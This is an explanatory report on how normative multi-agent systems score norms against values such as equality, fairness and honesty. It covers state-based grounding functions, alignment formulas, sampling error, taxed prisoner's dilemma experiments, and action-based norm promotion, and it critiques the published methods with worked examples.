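# Specifying values in multi-agent systems through measurable state features

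## Norms, states and values in systems of many agents

A multi-agent system is a group of people or programs that act in a shared environment, each with its own aims, so that what one achieves depends partly on what the others do. Examples include robots in a warehouse, traders on an online market and the taxpayers of a country. Whoever sets the rules usually wants certain outcomes, such as trade that is fair or robots that are safe to walk among. Fairness and safety are values, abstract standards by which people judge one situation better than another, and they can't be measured directly. However, a program can compute other quantities about the system, called state features, such as the gap between rich and poor or the number of robots on the same spot. One family of methods uses these features in place of the value and rates a rule as fair if, with the rule in force, the system tends to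 reach states whose features count as fair.

### A society as a set of states

The usual model is the labelled transition system, a triple (S, A, T). S is the set of states, and each state gives the values of all the system's variables at one moment. A is the set of actions. T, a subset of S × A × S, is the set of transitions, and (s, a, s′) belongs to T if action a can take the system from state s to state s′. For agents that act at the same time, Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use a for the joint action, which is everything the agents do in that step. A path is a sequence of transitions, each starting in the state where the previous one ended, and represents one possible history of the system.

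Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, use income tax to show how a norm can change where an action leads. If a person has x in money, the action "salary received" leads to a state in which the person has x + salary. If the country introduces a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a state in which the person has x + 0.8 × salary. With 1,000 euros in the bank and a salary of 2,000, the person ends up with 3,000 euros without the tax and 2,600 with it. More generally, they call the result of applying a set of norms to a world a "normative world", which has transitions and perhaps states that the original world lacked.

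In the example, 400 euros are missing from the state because it records only one person's money. Nobody can tell from this state whether the tax makes the society more equal. For that, the state would have to include everyone's wealth and the public fund that receives the tax. A program can only compute a feature from variables in the state, so a designer who leaves out a variable rules out, perhaps without noticing, any value that depends on it.

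Montes and Sierra describe the effect of norms slightly differently. For them, a normative system (a set of norms in force together, with all their parameters fixed) restricts T to the subset of transitions that remain possible. The two descriptions agree as long as the unregulated T already includes the transitions that the norms lead to. For example, if agents could hand over any sum they liked before the tax, T already included the transition in which a fifth of the salary goes to the public fund, and the tax removes the alternatives.

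### Norms as prescriptions

"Norm" has two meanings in this literature. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population until most agents follow it, without any authority imposing it. A prescription is an obligation, prohibition or permission issued by a designer or authority. Conte and Castelfranchi, in *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms* (1999), found that researchers in AI and rationality tended to treat norms as conventions, while philosophers of law such as Kelsen and Hart treated them as prescriptions. They tried to connect the two views with a hypothesis about how agents who perceive a regularity in others' behaviour come to assume that a norm lies behind it. Driving on the right could be a norm in either sense, depending on whether the habit spread among drivers or a highway code required it. Only prescriptions are of much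 use to a designer, since nobody can issue a convention, so "norm" means a prescription from here on.

*Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists the parts of a full norm specification: the agents who must fulfil the norm, the conditions that activate and deactivate it, the states it regulates, its type (obligation, permission or prohibition), and any rewards and punishments. For the income tax, earners must fulfil the obligation, payday activates it, and those who do not pay are fined.

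A norm can be enforced with or without a fine. It is *regimented* if the system makes the forbidden action impossible, as when payroll software deducts tax before the wage arrives. If earners file their own returns, they can cheat, so the authority has to monitor them and punish violations. Regimentation is often feasible in virtual environments but rarely on streets or in tax offices.

Montes and Sierra treat the regimented norm as the limiting case of the punished one, with the probability of detection set to 1. But an agent that is certain to be caught may still break the rule if the fine is small, so certain detection prevents violations only when the sanction also cancels the gain. The difference matters to anyone who judges norms by outcomes, because regimentation guarantees that certain transitions never occur, while the outcome under a punished norm also depends on how the agents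 weigh the fine.

### Why designers regulate agents they cannot rewrite

Research on practical reasoning tries to build good agents instead of good rules, by putting values into the scheme an agent uses to pick its plans or decide which rules to obey. Montes and Sierra grant that such agents are transparent and easy to explain. But the method requires a lot of hand-coded information and complete access to the agent's inner workings, and the host of a platform often did not write the agents that use it. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, describe open interaction systems, in which heterogeneous and autonomous agents meet. The owner of an online market, for example, cannot inspect or rewrite a customer's trading program, but can set fees, deposits and penalties.

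The field began with the same argument, made about robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a plan to populate a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer would control them all, and robots would come and go, so a central program would need rewriting at every arrival. Resolving each conflict as it arose would either overwhelm a central arbiter with requests or require the robots to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed a *social law*, an idea they credit to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. A social law is a set of restrictions fixed in advance, which every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

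### From traffic rules to moral values

A social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in every state where the condition φ holds. Prohibitions help the planner by narrowing down what can happen next, though each one also takes an option away. For example, a left turn at a junction without traffic rules may end in the side street or in a crash, and suitable rules let the planner rule out the crash.

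Shoham and Tennenholtz show how traffic laws can lengthen robots' routes on an n × n grid. Their strictest law makes every robot follow one fixed, snaking circuit of the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent square. A looser law, for robots that can sense others one square away, also prevents collisions and lets them plan near-optimal routes.

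They judged laws by the states that agents can reach. The designer marks some states as *focal*, and a law is "useful" if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a legal plan that is guaranteed to reach the second, whatever the other agents do. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but the designer only has to solve the problem once, before the system starts.

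Researchers have judged rules by the states they make reachable since the field began. The early criterion was pass-or-fail and covered only coordination, so a law that let every robot reach its goals would pass even if some robots waited much longer than others. Later work let the designer write the objective as a logical formula. Ågotnes and Wooldridge's "Optimal Social Laws" (2010) then replaced the pass-or-fail test with a problem that, according to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), counts both the benefit and the cost of implementing a law, which makes choosing a law a combinatorial optimisation problem. The formal language is computation tree logic, which expresses claims about what may or must happen as the future branches.

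Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory assumes agents obey the laws, and that some laws may look irrational to follow when different people design the agents. The 2026 paper still lists why a self-interested agent would obey a law that lowers its returns among the paradoxes of the subject.

Moral values were a late addition to the criteria for selecting norms. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) still chose among sets of norms by their "representation power" and cost, with a weight on each and a budget limiting the cost. It could consider social implications only as a quantified cost. A year later, Serramià and colleagues selected norms by the moral values of the society that would live under them. The formal model of Sierra and colleagues, which Montes and Sierra cite in a 2019 version, followed soon after. The important difference for this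 report is that Sierra's group wanted to calculate how strongly a norm supports a value, which Serramià and colleagues had taken as given.

### What a value is

That calculation needs an account of values, which Sierra's group took from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) attributes six features to all values. Values are beliefs linked to emotion, they refer to desirable goals, and they apply across specific actions and situations. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Each person ranks them by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what the person does.

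A value differs from a norm in that it is not tied to any one situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in school, in politics or among strangers. A norm such as a tax rate matters only where there is a tax.

The theory describes what people value and does not prove that any particular value is correct. Engineers borrow the concept without addressing that question. Montes and Sierra keep four of the features: a value is a concept or belief, transcends situations, refers to desirable goals and serves as a criterion of evaluation. They omit emotion, and the ranking matters only when several values compete.

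Values are hard to build into a program because they have to serve as standards for judging particular situations, yet they don't mention any situation themselves. People apply values to situations with little effort and, according to Schwartz, mostly without being aware of it, but a program needs explicit instructions for doing so. Montes and Sierra use equality as their example. In tax policy it can mean an effective redistribution of wealth, while between partners at home it might mean an even split of the chores. A program given only the word "equality" has nothing to compute. If it applied the tax definition to a household, it would compare the partners' bank balances and would not detect that one of them does all the washing.

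The designer therefore writes an explicit goal for each setting, which *grounds* the value there. The value stays the same across settings while the goal changes. The model represents each goal as a grounding function, which gives every state a number between -1 and 1.

Montes and Sierra formalise values through goals rather than through the deeper functions that Schwartz also describes, which are to help people meet biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. They prefer goals because one can check in the world whether a goal has been reached, because survival is hardly a concern for software, and because they want the designer alone to decide what a value means. This control also has drawbacks, since the agents never work out for themselves what equality means in a new setting, and nothing in the model corrects a designer's poor choice of goal.

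### The consequentialist view of norms

On the consequentialist view, a norm promotes a value to the extent that the states it brings about promote that value. A tax law promotes equality if wealth ends up more evenly spread under it, regardless of the law's stated purpose. Montes and Sierra hold that one has to establish empirically, from outcomes, whether a norm promotes a value. A rival view attaches the value to the norm or the action itself.

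Sierra and colleagues build this view on four assumptions. The first is Schwartz's account of values. The second is consequentialism about values, which holds that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. Given these two assumptions, a value can be used to grade states, and to grade an action by comparing the state before it with the state after. The third assumption is that norms are a means of encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. They work through incentives that change what an action leads to, as the 20% tax does.

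The fourth assumption concerns the environment. Sierra and colleagues assume an open, online, regulated system in which the agents are separate from the social world. That world has a fixed ontology, meaning a set list of the kinds of things it can contain. At any moment it has exactly one explicit state, the same for all agents, which changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the rules. A trading platform comes close to this, since its database practically is the state, whereas a tax authority does not, because people hide income and the features it computes describe only the declared economy. Allowing only compliant actions also fits poorly with norms that work by incentive, because it rules out cheating. Montes and Sierra do include cheating in their tax model, where some agents try to evade payment and the chance of catching them is one of the quantities that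 the norms set.

Sierra and colleagues concede in a footnote that consequentialism also eventually requires commensurable values, that is, values one can compare on a common scale. It does not determine which scale to use, so two designers of the same system may pick different variables to stand for equality, score those variables differently, and add up the results in different ways.

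## Scoring a norm by the states it leads to

Suppose a designer has settled on a grounding function f for equality. To score a norm, the designer applies the norm to the world and has a program generate many paths from the starting state. The program uses f to evaluate the states on those paths, and the average result is the norm's alignment score. One main version of this calculation evaluates every step of a path, and the other evaluates only the final state.

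### Two formulas

Sierra and colleagues start from a preference function, Prf(s, s′), which gives the degree to which an agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to a value. It runs from -1 (s′ is much worse) to 1 (s′ is much better). The score of a norm is the average preference per transition in the normative world:

Algn = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all transitions on all paths) / (total number of transitions)

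Most worlds have far too many paths to list, so the proposed method is to draw some of them at random (Monte Carlo sampling). With x sampled paths of l transitions each, the program adds up all the preferences and divides by x × l. Because the preferences belong to one agent, the score does too, and two agents can disagree about how well a tax serves equality.

Montes and Sierra define the alignment of a normative system N by the final state alone:

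Algn(N) = E[f(final state)]

E is the expected value, the average over paths weighted by each path's probability under N. In the tax model, 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100. The program simulates 500 paths of 10 rounds of taxation and redistribution, computes f from each path's final wealth distribution, and averages the 500 results.

An earlier paper, Montes and Sierra's *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), gives the reason for the change. They took the view of a policy-maker with a long-term target, who cares how good the eventual state of affairs is, not how the society got there. They also replaced the individual agent's preferences with the standards of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who grades the whole society at once. They considered this the bigger departure from the original model.

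### When the two formulas agree

For one family of preferences the choice of formula makes no difference to the ranking. Suppose the preference for s′ over s is simply the difference in their grades, Prf(s, s′) = f(s′) - f(s). (With f between -1 and 1 this can reach 2, so it needs halving to fit the permitted range, but halving every score leaves their order alone.) Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the preferences add up to

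[f(s₁) - f(s₀)] + [f(s₂) - f(s₁)] + … + [f(sₙ) - f(sₙ₋₁)] = f(sₙ) - f(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only f(sₙ) - f(s₀). Averaged over paths, the score per transition is (E[f(sₙ)] - f(s₀)) / n. If all the norms being compared start from the same state and run for the same number of steps, the norm with the highest expected value of f(sₙ) also has the highest score per transition.

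When paths differ in length, gain per step and final state can rank norms differently. A norm that raises f by 0.6 in two steps gains 0.3 per step, while one that raises it by 0.8 in four steps gains 0.2 per step but ends in the better state. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the formula per transition but average within each path before averaging across paths, so a long path counts no more than a short one. Averaging in this order gives the same result when all paths have the same length, and it would not reverse the ranking in the example.

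Preferences must also be additive, meaning that the preference for s″ over s equals the preference for s′ over s plus the preference for s″ over s′. Whenever this holds, a grounding function exists, because the designer can pick any reference state and let f(s) be the preference for s over it. But Barez and Torr warn that preferences need not be additive. Suppose a player's preference for a new state over the previous one is the share of their new total that they just earned. Going from 0 to 9 to 12 gives 9/9 + 3/12 = 1.25, while going from 0 to 3 to 12 gives 3/3 + 9/12 = 1.75. Both paths end with 12, so no function of the player's final total can reproduce the difference.

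Even when the score per transition and the grade of the final state rank rules the same way, they measure different things. In a driving example from Barez and Torr, a car that always drives slowly stays in the state "safe", so the rule "always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety. The rule "drive fast when safe" can lead to "unsafe" and then to "accident", and Barez and Torr put its score at about -0.22. This ranking is sensible, but a rule that kept a car in the state "accident" would also score 0. The score per transition measures improvement, so a designer who wants to know how good things are under a rule needs the grade of the final state.

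### Comparing a norm with doing nothing

Both groups define the *relative alignment* of two norms as the score of the first minus the score of the second. A positive result means that the first norm serves the value better. Relative alignment also lets the final-state formula measure improvement. In 2021 Montes and Sierra introduced a baseline normative system under which the state never changes. In their tax model, the baseline collects no taxes, catches no evaders and imposes no fines. Every path under the baseline ends where it began, so the baseline's score is f(s₀). The relative alignment of a norm against it is therefore E[f(sₙ)] - f(s₀), which equals the telescoped sum before division by n.

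The tax model shows why a raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For equality, the baseline is 0.34 and the best tax system found scores 0.95, an improvement of 0.61. "Fairness" in this model is high when the agents who evade tax end up in the poorest fifth of the population. About a fifth of evaders start there by chance, which gives a baseline of -0.59. The best system for fairness scores 0.93, an improvement of 1.52. A tax system that scored 0 on both values would make the society less equal than it was at the start but much fairer.

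### What happens along the way

A sum that telescopes does not depend on the middle of the path, and neither does the grade of the final state. Suppose three norms each lead to a single path of five steps, starting from a state with grade 0:

| Path | Grades after each step | Final state | Change per step | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
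| Terrible middle | 0.6, -0.9, -0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | -0.9 |
| Late collapse | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, -0.6 | -0.6 | -0.12 | 0.52 | -0.6 |

Both published formulas rank the path with the terrible middle first. If the grades stood for safety, the designer would have chosen the norm that puts people in danger for two steps out of five. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that one could instead grade all the visited states and take the average or minimum of the grades. Either method would rank that path last.

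An average suits values for which good periods can make up for bad ones, such as income over a working life. But it penalizes the late collapse only lightly, because four good states outweigh the bad one. The minimum suits values for which nothing makes up for the worst moment, such as the safety of people near a robot. A path's minimum can fall but never rise as the path gets longer, so norms should be compared over paths of equal length here too.

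None of these methods helps if the simulation stops too early. If the program had cut the paths off after four steps, the path that collapses would have scored 0.8 on the final state, the average and the minimum, beating the other two on all three. Montes and Sierra fix the length of paths for computational convenience, but that length also determines which consequences affect the score.

Other weightings are possible. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a designer might prefer steady improvement to fluctuation, or give the distant future more weight than the near future. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, note that other fields typically discount what happens later. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a plain sum, assuming that a path's alignment with a value is the total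 of the rewards for its steps. Its example is a road trip, scored by adding up the efficiency or sustainability of each road segment. A sum makes sense there because a longer drive burns more fuel, whereas an average would rate a long detour as highly as a short trip on similar roads.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test their formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 6 each, and if both defect they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players repeat the game, and the state records how much each has accumulated.

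They compare three norms. The first imposes no tax. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. Suppose the players start with nothing, cooperate in one round, and in the next round only β defects:

| Norm | After mutual cooperation | After β alone defects | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
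| No tax | (6, 6) | (6, 15) | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Incremental tax | (3, 3) | (3, 7) | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Flat tax | (4, 4) | (4, 10) | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The relative gap is the difference between the two totals divided by the larger one. A flat tax cannot change it, because the tax multiplies both the difference and the larger total by two thirds. The incremental tax narrows the gap because it takes a larger share of large gains. It also leaves both players poorer than the flat tax does, which the relative gap does not measure.

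For the experiment they wrote four formulas that an agent might use for "equality", all from α's point of view:

- *Falling gap*: the relative gap before the round minus the relative gap after it.
- *Shared gain*: one minus the new relative gap, multiplied by α's proportional gain, which is the share of α's new total that came from this round.
- *Faster growth*: half of α's proportional gain minus half of β's.
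- *Own gain*: α's proportional gain alone, regardless of equality.

Only the falling gap has the difference form that telescopes. The formula for faster growth does not quite match its description, under which α prefers personal gain only if equality does not fall. Suppose α has 12 and β has 3. If α defects while β cooperates, the totals become 21 and 3. The relative gap widens from 0.75 to 0.86, yet the formula gives a positive preference of 0.21.

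The program sampled 20,000 paths of 10 rounds for each case. In four of the cases, one player always made the same choice while the other chose at random. Under the falling gap, the incremental tax came first in all four, and no tax and the flat tax tied for second. Under shared gain and faster growth, the three norms tied except when β always defected, where the incremental tax again came first. The incremental tax makes the most difference when β always defects. If α cooperates in five of the ten rounds, the totals are (15, 60) without a tax and (15, 35) with the incremental tax, so the relative gap falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

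The rankings for own gain depended on how the players behaved, even though the norms and α's idea of equality stayed the same. When α always cooperated, having no tax ranked first, the flat tax second and the incremental tax last, since a gain of 6 leaves α with 6, 4 or 3 respectively. When β always defected, α could earn only 0 or 3 per round. The incremental tax takes nothing from gains this small, so it tied for first with having no tax, and the flat tax came last.

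Sierra and colleagues do not state how much money the players have at the start, but the rankings for own gain imply that α has some. If α started from zero and always cooperated, its proportional gains would be the same under all three norms, and the norms would tie. With starting money that is not taxed, a flat tax on gains narrows the relative gap slightly, so its tie with no tax can only be approximate.

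They also report that all three norms tie under every formula when both players choose at random, because the society is then already egalitarian. The tie does not follow for the falling gap, because the program measures the gap within each game. Random players are equal on average over many games, but one of them usually gets ahead in any single game. If both start with nothing and have even odds, the expected gap after ten rounds is about 0.28 without a tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax, so the incremental tax should still come first.

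### How many paths are enough

A score from sampled paths varies from one run of the program to the next. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between the sample's average and the average over all possible paths. It equals the standard deviation of the path scores divided by the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many paths. Scores between -1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, reached when half the paths score 1 and half score -1. The standard error for m paths is therefore at most 1/√m, which is about 0.045 for the 500 paths of the tax model, 0.01 for 10,000 paths and 0.007 for 20,000.

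The standard error is larger when comparing two norms than when scoring one, because both scores vary. With 500 separate paths for each norm, the standard error of the relative alignment can reach 0.063, so a lead of 0.05 might be due to sampling error.

These are worst cases, and the error is often much smaller. No path can score above 1, so when the average is 0.95 the scores can't vary much, and the standard error with 500 paths is at most 0.014. In the prisoner's dilemma, scoring the falling gap over ten rounds from zero gives each path between -0.1 and 0, because the program divides the final gap by ten. The standard error is then at most 0.0004 with 20,000 paths. When α always cooperates, the incremental tax leads by roughly 0.003 per round, which 20,000 paths are enough to detect. With 500 paths the bound would be 0.002, nearly as large as the lead.

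### The behaviour behind the paths

Using more paths makes the average more precise but does not make the simulated behaviour more realistic. Sierra and colleagues' definition gives every path and every transition equal weight. They admit this assumption is false, because norms make some states easier to reach than others and people do not choose their actions at random. They keep it for simplicity and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths where the probabilities are available. Barez and Torr make the same assumption, even though their driving example includes probabilities, such as a 0.6 chance that driving fast in an unsafe state ends in an accident.

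One problem with equal weights is that the score depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If a car can drive slowly or fast, half of its transitions are risky. If the designer lists "fast in the left lane" and "fast in the right lane" as separate actions, two thirds of the transitions are risky, although the traffic has not changed.

Equal weights also cannot represent deterrence. Suppose that paying a tax leads to a state with grade 0.8 and evading it leads to one with grade -0.2. With equal weights the norm scores 0.3, however large the fine for evasion. If the fine leads nine people in ten to pay, the score should be 0.7. A norm that works through incentives makes some transitions rarer, so a model with fixed probabilities leaves out most of its effect.

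The final-state formula avoids the assumption in principle, because an expected value uses the actual probability of each path. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and they depend on how the agents decide. In the tax model of Montes and Sierra, 10 of the 200 agents always try to evade payment and the other 190 always pay, so a higher fine takes more money from evaders who are caught but never deters anyone. Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behavior to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to change with how the agents reason and with the mix of agents in the society.

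Their 2020 prisoner's dilemma shows how much the players' behaviour can affect a norm's score. The game has the same payoffs but no taxes, and both players start from zero. The preference for equality is 1 - 2|x - y|/(x + y), where x and y are the players' totals. Because it depends only on the state reached, the formula per transition becomes an average over the visited states. If both players always cooperate, or both always defect, their totals stay equal and the rules score 1 for equality, the maximum. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, one player has everything after every round and the same rules score -1, the minimum.

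Montes and Sierra also let α respond to β, who cooperates with a fixed probability, and sampled 10,000 paths of 10 rounds. When α played tit-for-tat, copying β's previous move, the score for equality stayed nearly constant however often β cooperated. When α mostly cooperated or mostly defected, the score depended strongly on how often β cooperated.

The tax experiment by Sierra and colleagues keeps the players' behaviour the same under every norm, which probably makes the incremental tax look better than it is. After that tax, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the same as mutual defection. Players who had kept cooperating because both gained from it would lose their reason to do so. Agents may also change their behaviour to influence the measure itself.

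Nobody knows in advance how agents will behave, so a designer can compute the score under several plausible models of behaviour and check whether the ranking holds. In the four cases with one predictable player, the incremental tax's ranking holds when the score measures the falling gap, but not when it measures own gain. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, criticise earlier work for not considering differences between agents, and add decentralised reasoning to the model.

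A good model of the agents can also go out of date. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, argue that a fit between norms and members' values is never permanent, because members join and leave and their values change. In the tax model, even a change in the number of evaders can matter. The poorest fifth holds 40 agents, so all 10 evaders can end up there and fairness can reach 1. With 50 evaders, at most 80% would fit, and no tax system could score above 0.6 for fairness unless the designer rewrote the grounding function.

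## Judging norms by actions instead of outcomes

All the scores so far depend on a forecast of what agents will do under a norm. A rival approach is to judge a norm by the actions it requires, permits or forbids, without forecasting behaviour. On this view, a ban on lying supports honesty because lying is dishonest, whether or not the ban changes anyone's behaviour. Marc Serramia, Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues have worked on this approach since 2018, and in that time they have changed their account of what makes a norm support a value.

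### Support as an input

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) assume that a regulator has a list of candidate norms and a ranking of the society's values. For each norm and each value, the regulator supplies a number from -1 to 1 for how far the norm's goal promotes the value. A program turns the ranking into weights, multiplies each number by the value's weight, and adds up the products. A solver then finds the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets that contain incompatible or redundant norms. The hardest problems with 5,000 norms took about 280 seconds to solve on an ordinary PC.

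Serramia and colleagues use the example of border control at an airport. Letting everyone cross freely has support 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, while each check, such as filling in a form, has support -1 for free movement and 1 for safety. Suppose free movement has weight 2 and safety weight 1. The permission to cross scores 2 - 1 = 1 and each check scores -2 + 1 = -1, so the best choice is the permission alone. Yet they report that the best choice is the permission plus a form for either locals or visitors, which scores 0. Their answer is correct only if negative support counts as zero.

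Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, criticised the use of numbers. Regulators find it hard to say how strongly a norm promotes a value, and turning their impressions into numbers is prone to error and bias. The weights could also let several norms for a minor value outweigh one norm for a major value. In a longer version of the airport example, showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a customs form score 1 each and together outscore free crossing, which scores 2, even though the society prefers free movement.

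In the 2020 method, the regulator only says whether a norm promotes a value. When each norm promotes a single value, as at the airport, the program compares sets of norms by how many they contain for the top value, and compares them on the next value only if they tie. Free crossing gets a weight of 7 and the six safety norms get 1 each, so all six together could not outweigh it. But if the society ranks the two values equally, three checks beat free crossing because there are three of them, whereas the same checks written as a single norm would tie with it.

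Both methods take as given the quantity that Montes and Sierra set out to compute. This does little harm in the airport example, where free crossing clearly promotes free movement. It is a serious gap for a tax, because the regulator wants to find out whether a rate of 30% serves equality better than 20%.

### From judged actions to scored norms

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, address the gap directly. They observe that researchers often use functions linking norms to values but seldom define them mathematically, and name the model of Sierra's group as an exception. Their own definition starts from actions. Each value v comes with two *value judgement functions*, which give every action a number from -1 to 1:

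- α⁺(a) is how praiseworthy it is, by the standard of v, to perform action a.
- α⁻(a) is how praiseworthy it is not to perform it.

Negative numbers mean blame. The product of the two numbers must not be positive, so that no action is praiseworthy both to perform and to skip, or blameworthy both ways. The *norm promotion function* then computes how far a norm promotes the value:

- Obligation to do a: (α⁺(a) - α⁻(a)) / 2
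- Permission to do a: k × (α⁺(a) - α⁻(a)) / 2
- Prohibition of a: -(α⁺(a) - α⁻(a)) / 2

The decision-maker chooses k between 0 and 1. A small k favours obligations and prohibitions over permissions.

They illustrate this with agents who find litter on their way somewhere. For civility, cleaning up litter in one's path gets 0.8 to perform and 0 to skip, since the litter is not the agent's own. For timeliness it gets -0.5 to perform and 0.5 to skip, because cleaning takes time. With k = 1, and civility counting twice as much as timeliness, the three candidate norms score as follows:

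| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's path | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | -1 | 1 | -1 |

A solver treats each norm as a variable that is 1 if the norm is in force and 0 if not, and maximises the total subject to the constraints. Here the constraints allow only one of the three norms, so it picks the duty to clean up litter in one's path.

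The formula counts some obligations as promoting a value when the traditional account would not. In that account, which Serramia and colleagues start from, an obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip. Cleaning up someone else's litter is good to perform but not bad to skip, which philosophers call supererogatory, yet the formula gives the duty to do it 0.4 for civility. For an action that a value favours, the permission can tie with the obligation but never score higher. Only a second value, such as timeliness here, can make permission the better choice for the program.

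### What goes into a judgement

Earlier methods took the score for each norm as given. In the 2023 method, a regulator judges each action once, and the scores for requiring, permitting and forbidding it follow consistently from that judgement. The judgements are still inputs, so the numbers assigned to actions remain unexplained.

Those numbers are often based on predictions. Serramia and colleagues give kicking litter aside -1 for civility because it could spill rubbish, block someone's path or even hurt someone. These are outcomes, estimated informally instead of simulated. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is "inherently utilitarian".

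They also tried the method on the European Values Study, a large survey, using 2017 answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. Respondents who considered religion important represented the value "religion", and the others represented "permissiveness". Each value's weight was its group's share of respondents, and its judgement of an action was the group's average answer on a scale from -1 to 1. Permitting adoption by homosexual couples scored 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and -0.62 in Albania. The method therefore recommended permitting it in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting it in Albania. It gave the same results for divorce in justified cases.

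However, when the weights are the groups' shares and the judgements are the groups' averages, the weighted sum is the average answer of all respondents (apart from missing answers). In Sweden, for example, 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The two values then have no effect on the result, and the method permits whatever people approve of on average. The survey question on adoption also asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which is largely a question about results. Serramia and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They argue that permissiveness suits questions about homosexual couples and divorce better than secularism would, but they do not discuss the choice of values thoroughly.

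Adding up the scores of individual norms also hides how the norms combine. Suppose a tax and a means-tested benefit each score well on equality, but together take away nearly all that a poor worker earns from an extra hour. The sum of their scores would not show this unless the regulator had marked the two norms as incompatible. Simulating both norms together could show it, provided that the simulated workers respond to what they earn.

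### A ban on lying

Judging by outcomes has the opposite weakness. For example, 100 sellers in an online market might each offer a used bicycle for 100 euros, which is what it is worth. If there is no rule against lying, 30 of them invent a rival bidder to reassure the buyer about the price. If lying is banned and fined, only 5 do. All the buyers would have bought anyway, so the outcome is the same with or without the ban, and each buyer gets a bicycle worth what they paid.

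If the state records only money and bicycles, any score based on the final state is the same under both rules, whichever value it measures, so the relative alignment of the ban is 0. If the sellers were lying about cracked frames, the ban's relative alignment with fair trade would be positive, because the buyers would have overpaid. But the score would reflect only the overpayment, not the deceit.

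Suppose the designer judges norms by actions, and rates lying at -0.8 for honesty and not lying at 0.4. The ban scores -(-0.8 - 0.4)/2 = 0.6. With k = 0.5, permission to lie scores -0.3. The ban scores higher, as it should if honesty matters in its own right. But it would also score 0.6 if nobody enforced it and 30 sellers still invented bidders.

Rights raise the same problem as deceit. If an official takes someone's bicycle and leaves 100 euros on the doorstep, each of them has what they would have had after a voluntary sale, although the owner never agreed.

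A single history may not show whether a procedure was fair. Suppose two traders want the last stall in a street market, and the official either tosses a coin or gives the stall to the trader who is a friend. Either way, one trader gets the stall, and a feature that measures equality of holdings gives the same grade whichever trader it is, so the average grade over all possible histories is also the same. The unfairness lies in the traders' chances of getting the stall, which are equal with the coin toss but 1 for the friend and 0 for the other trader when the official chooses. A designer can detect this by averaging each trader's holdings over all possible histories and then grading those averages, instead of grading each history and averaging the grades.

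Opponents can also object that an outcome-based score depends on who is in the population. Among regular traders who depend on their reputation, perhaps nobody would lie with or without the ban, so the ban would score no better than having no rule. A consequentialist accepts this, since a rule that changes nothing does no good, but someone who thinks the rule should condemn lying even where nobody is tempted will find it absurd.

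### Putting the past into the state

A consequentialist designer can meet some of these objections by recording past actions in the state. Suppose the state includes a counter L of lies told, and the grounding function for honesty is 1 - 2L/100. The market scores 0.4 with no rule and 0.9 with the ban, so the relative alignment of the ban rises from 0 to 0.5. Unlike the action-based score, this score would fall if sellers ignored the ban.

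In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) use a similar method for a community whose members help one another. They define fairness as nobody asking for help more often than they offer it, which a program can check only if the state counts each member's requests and offers.

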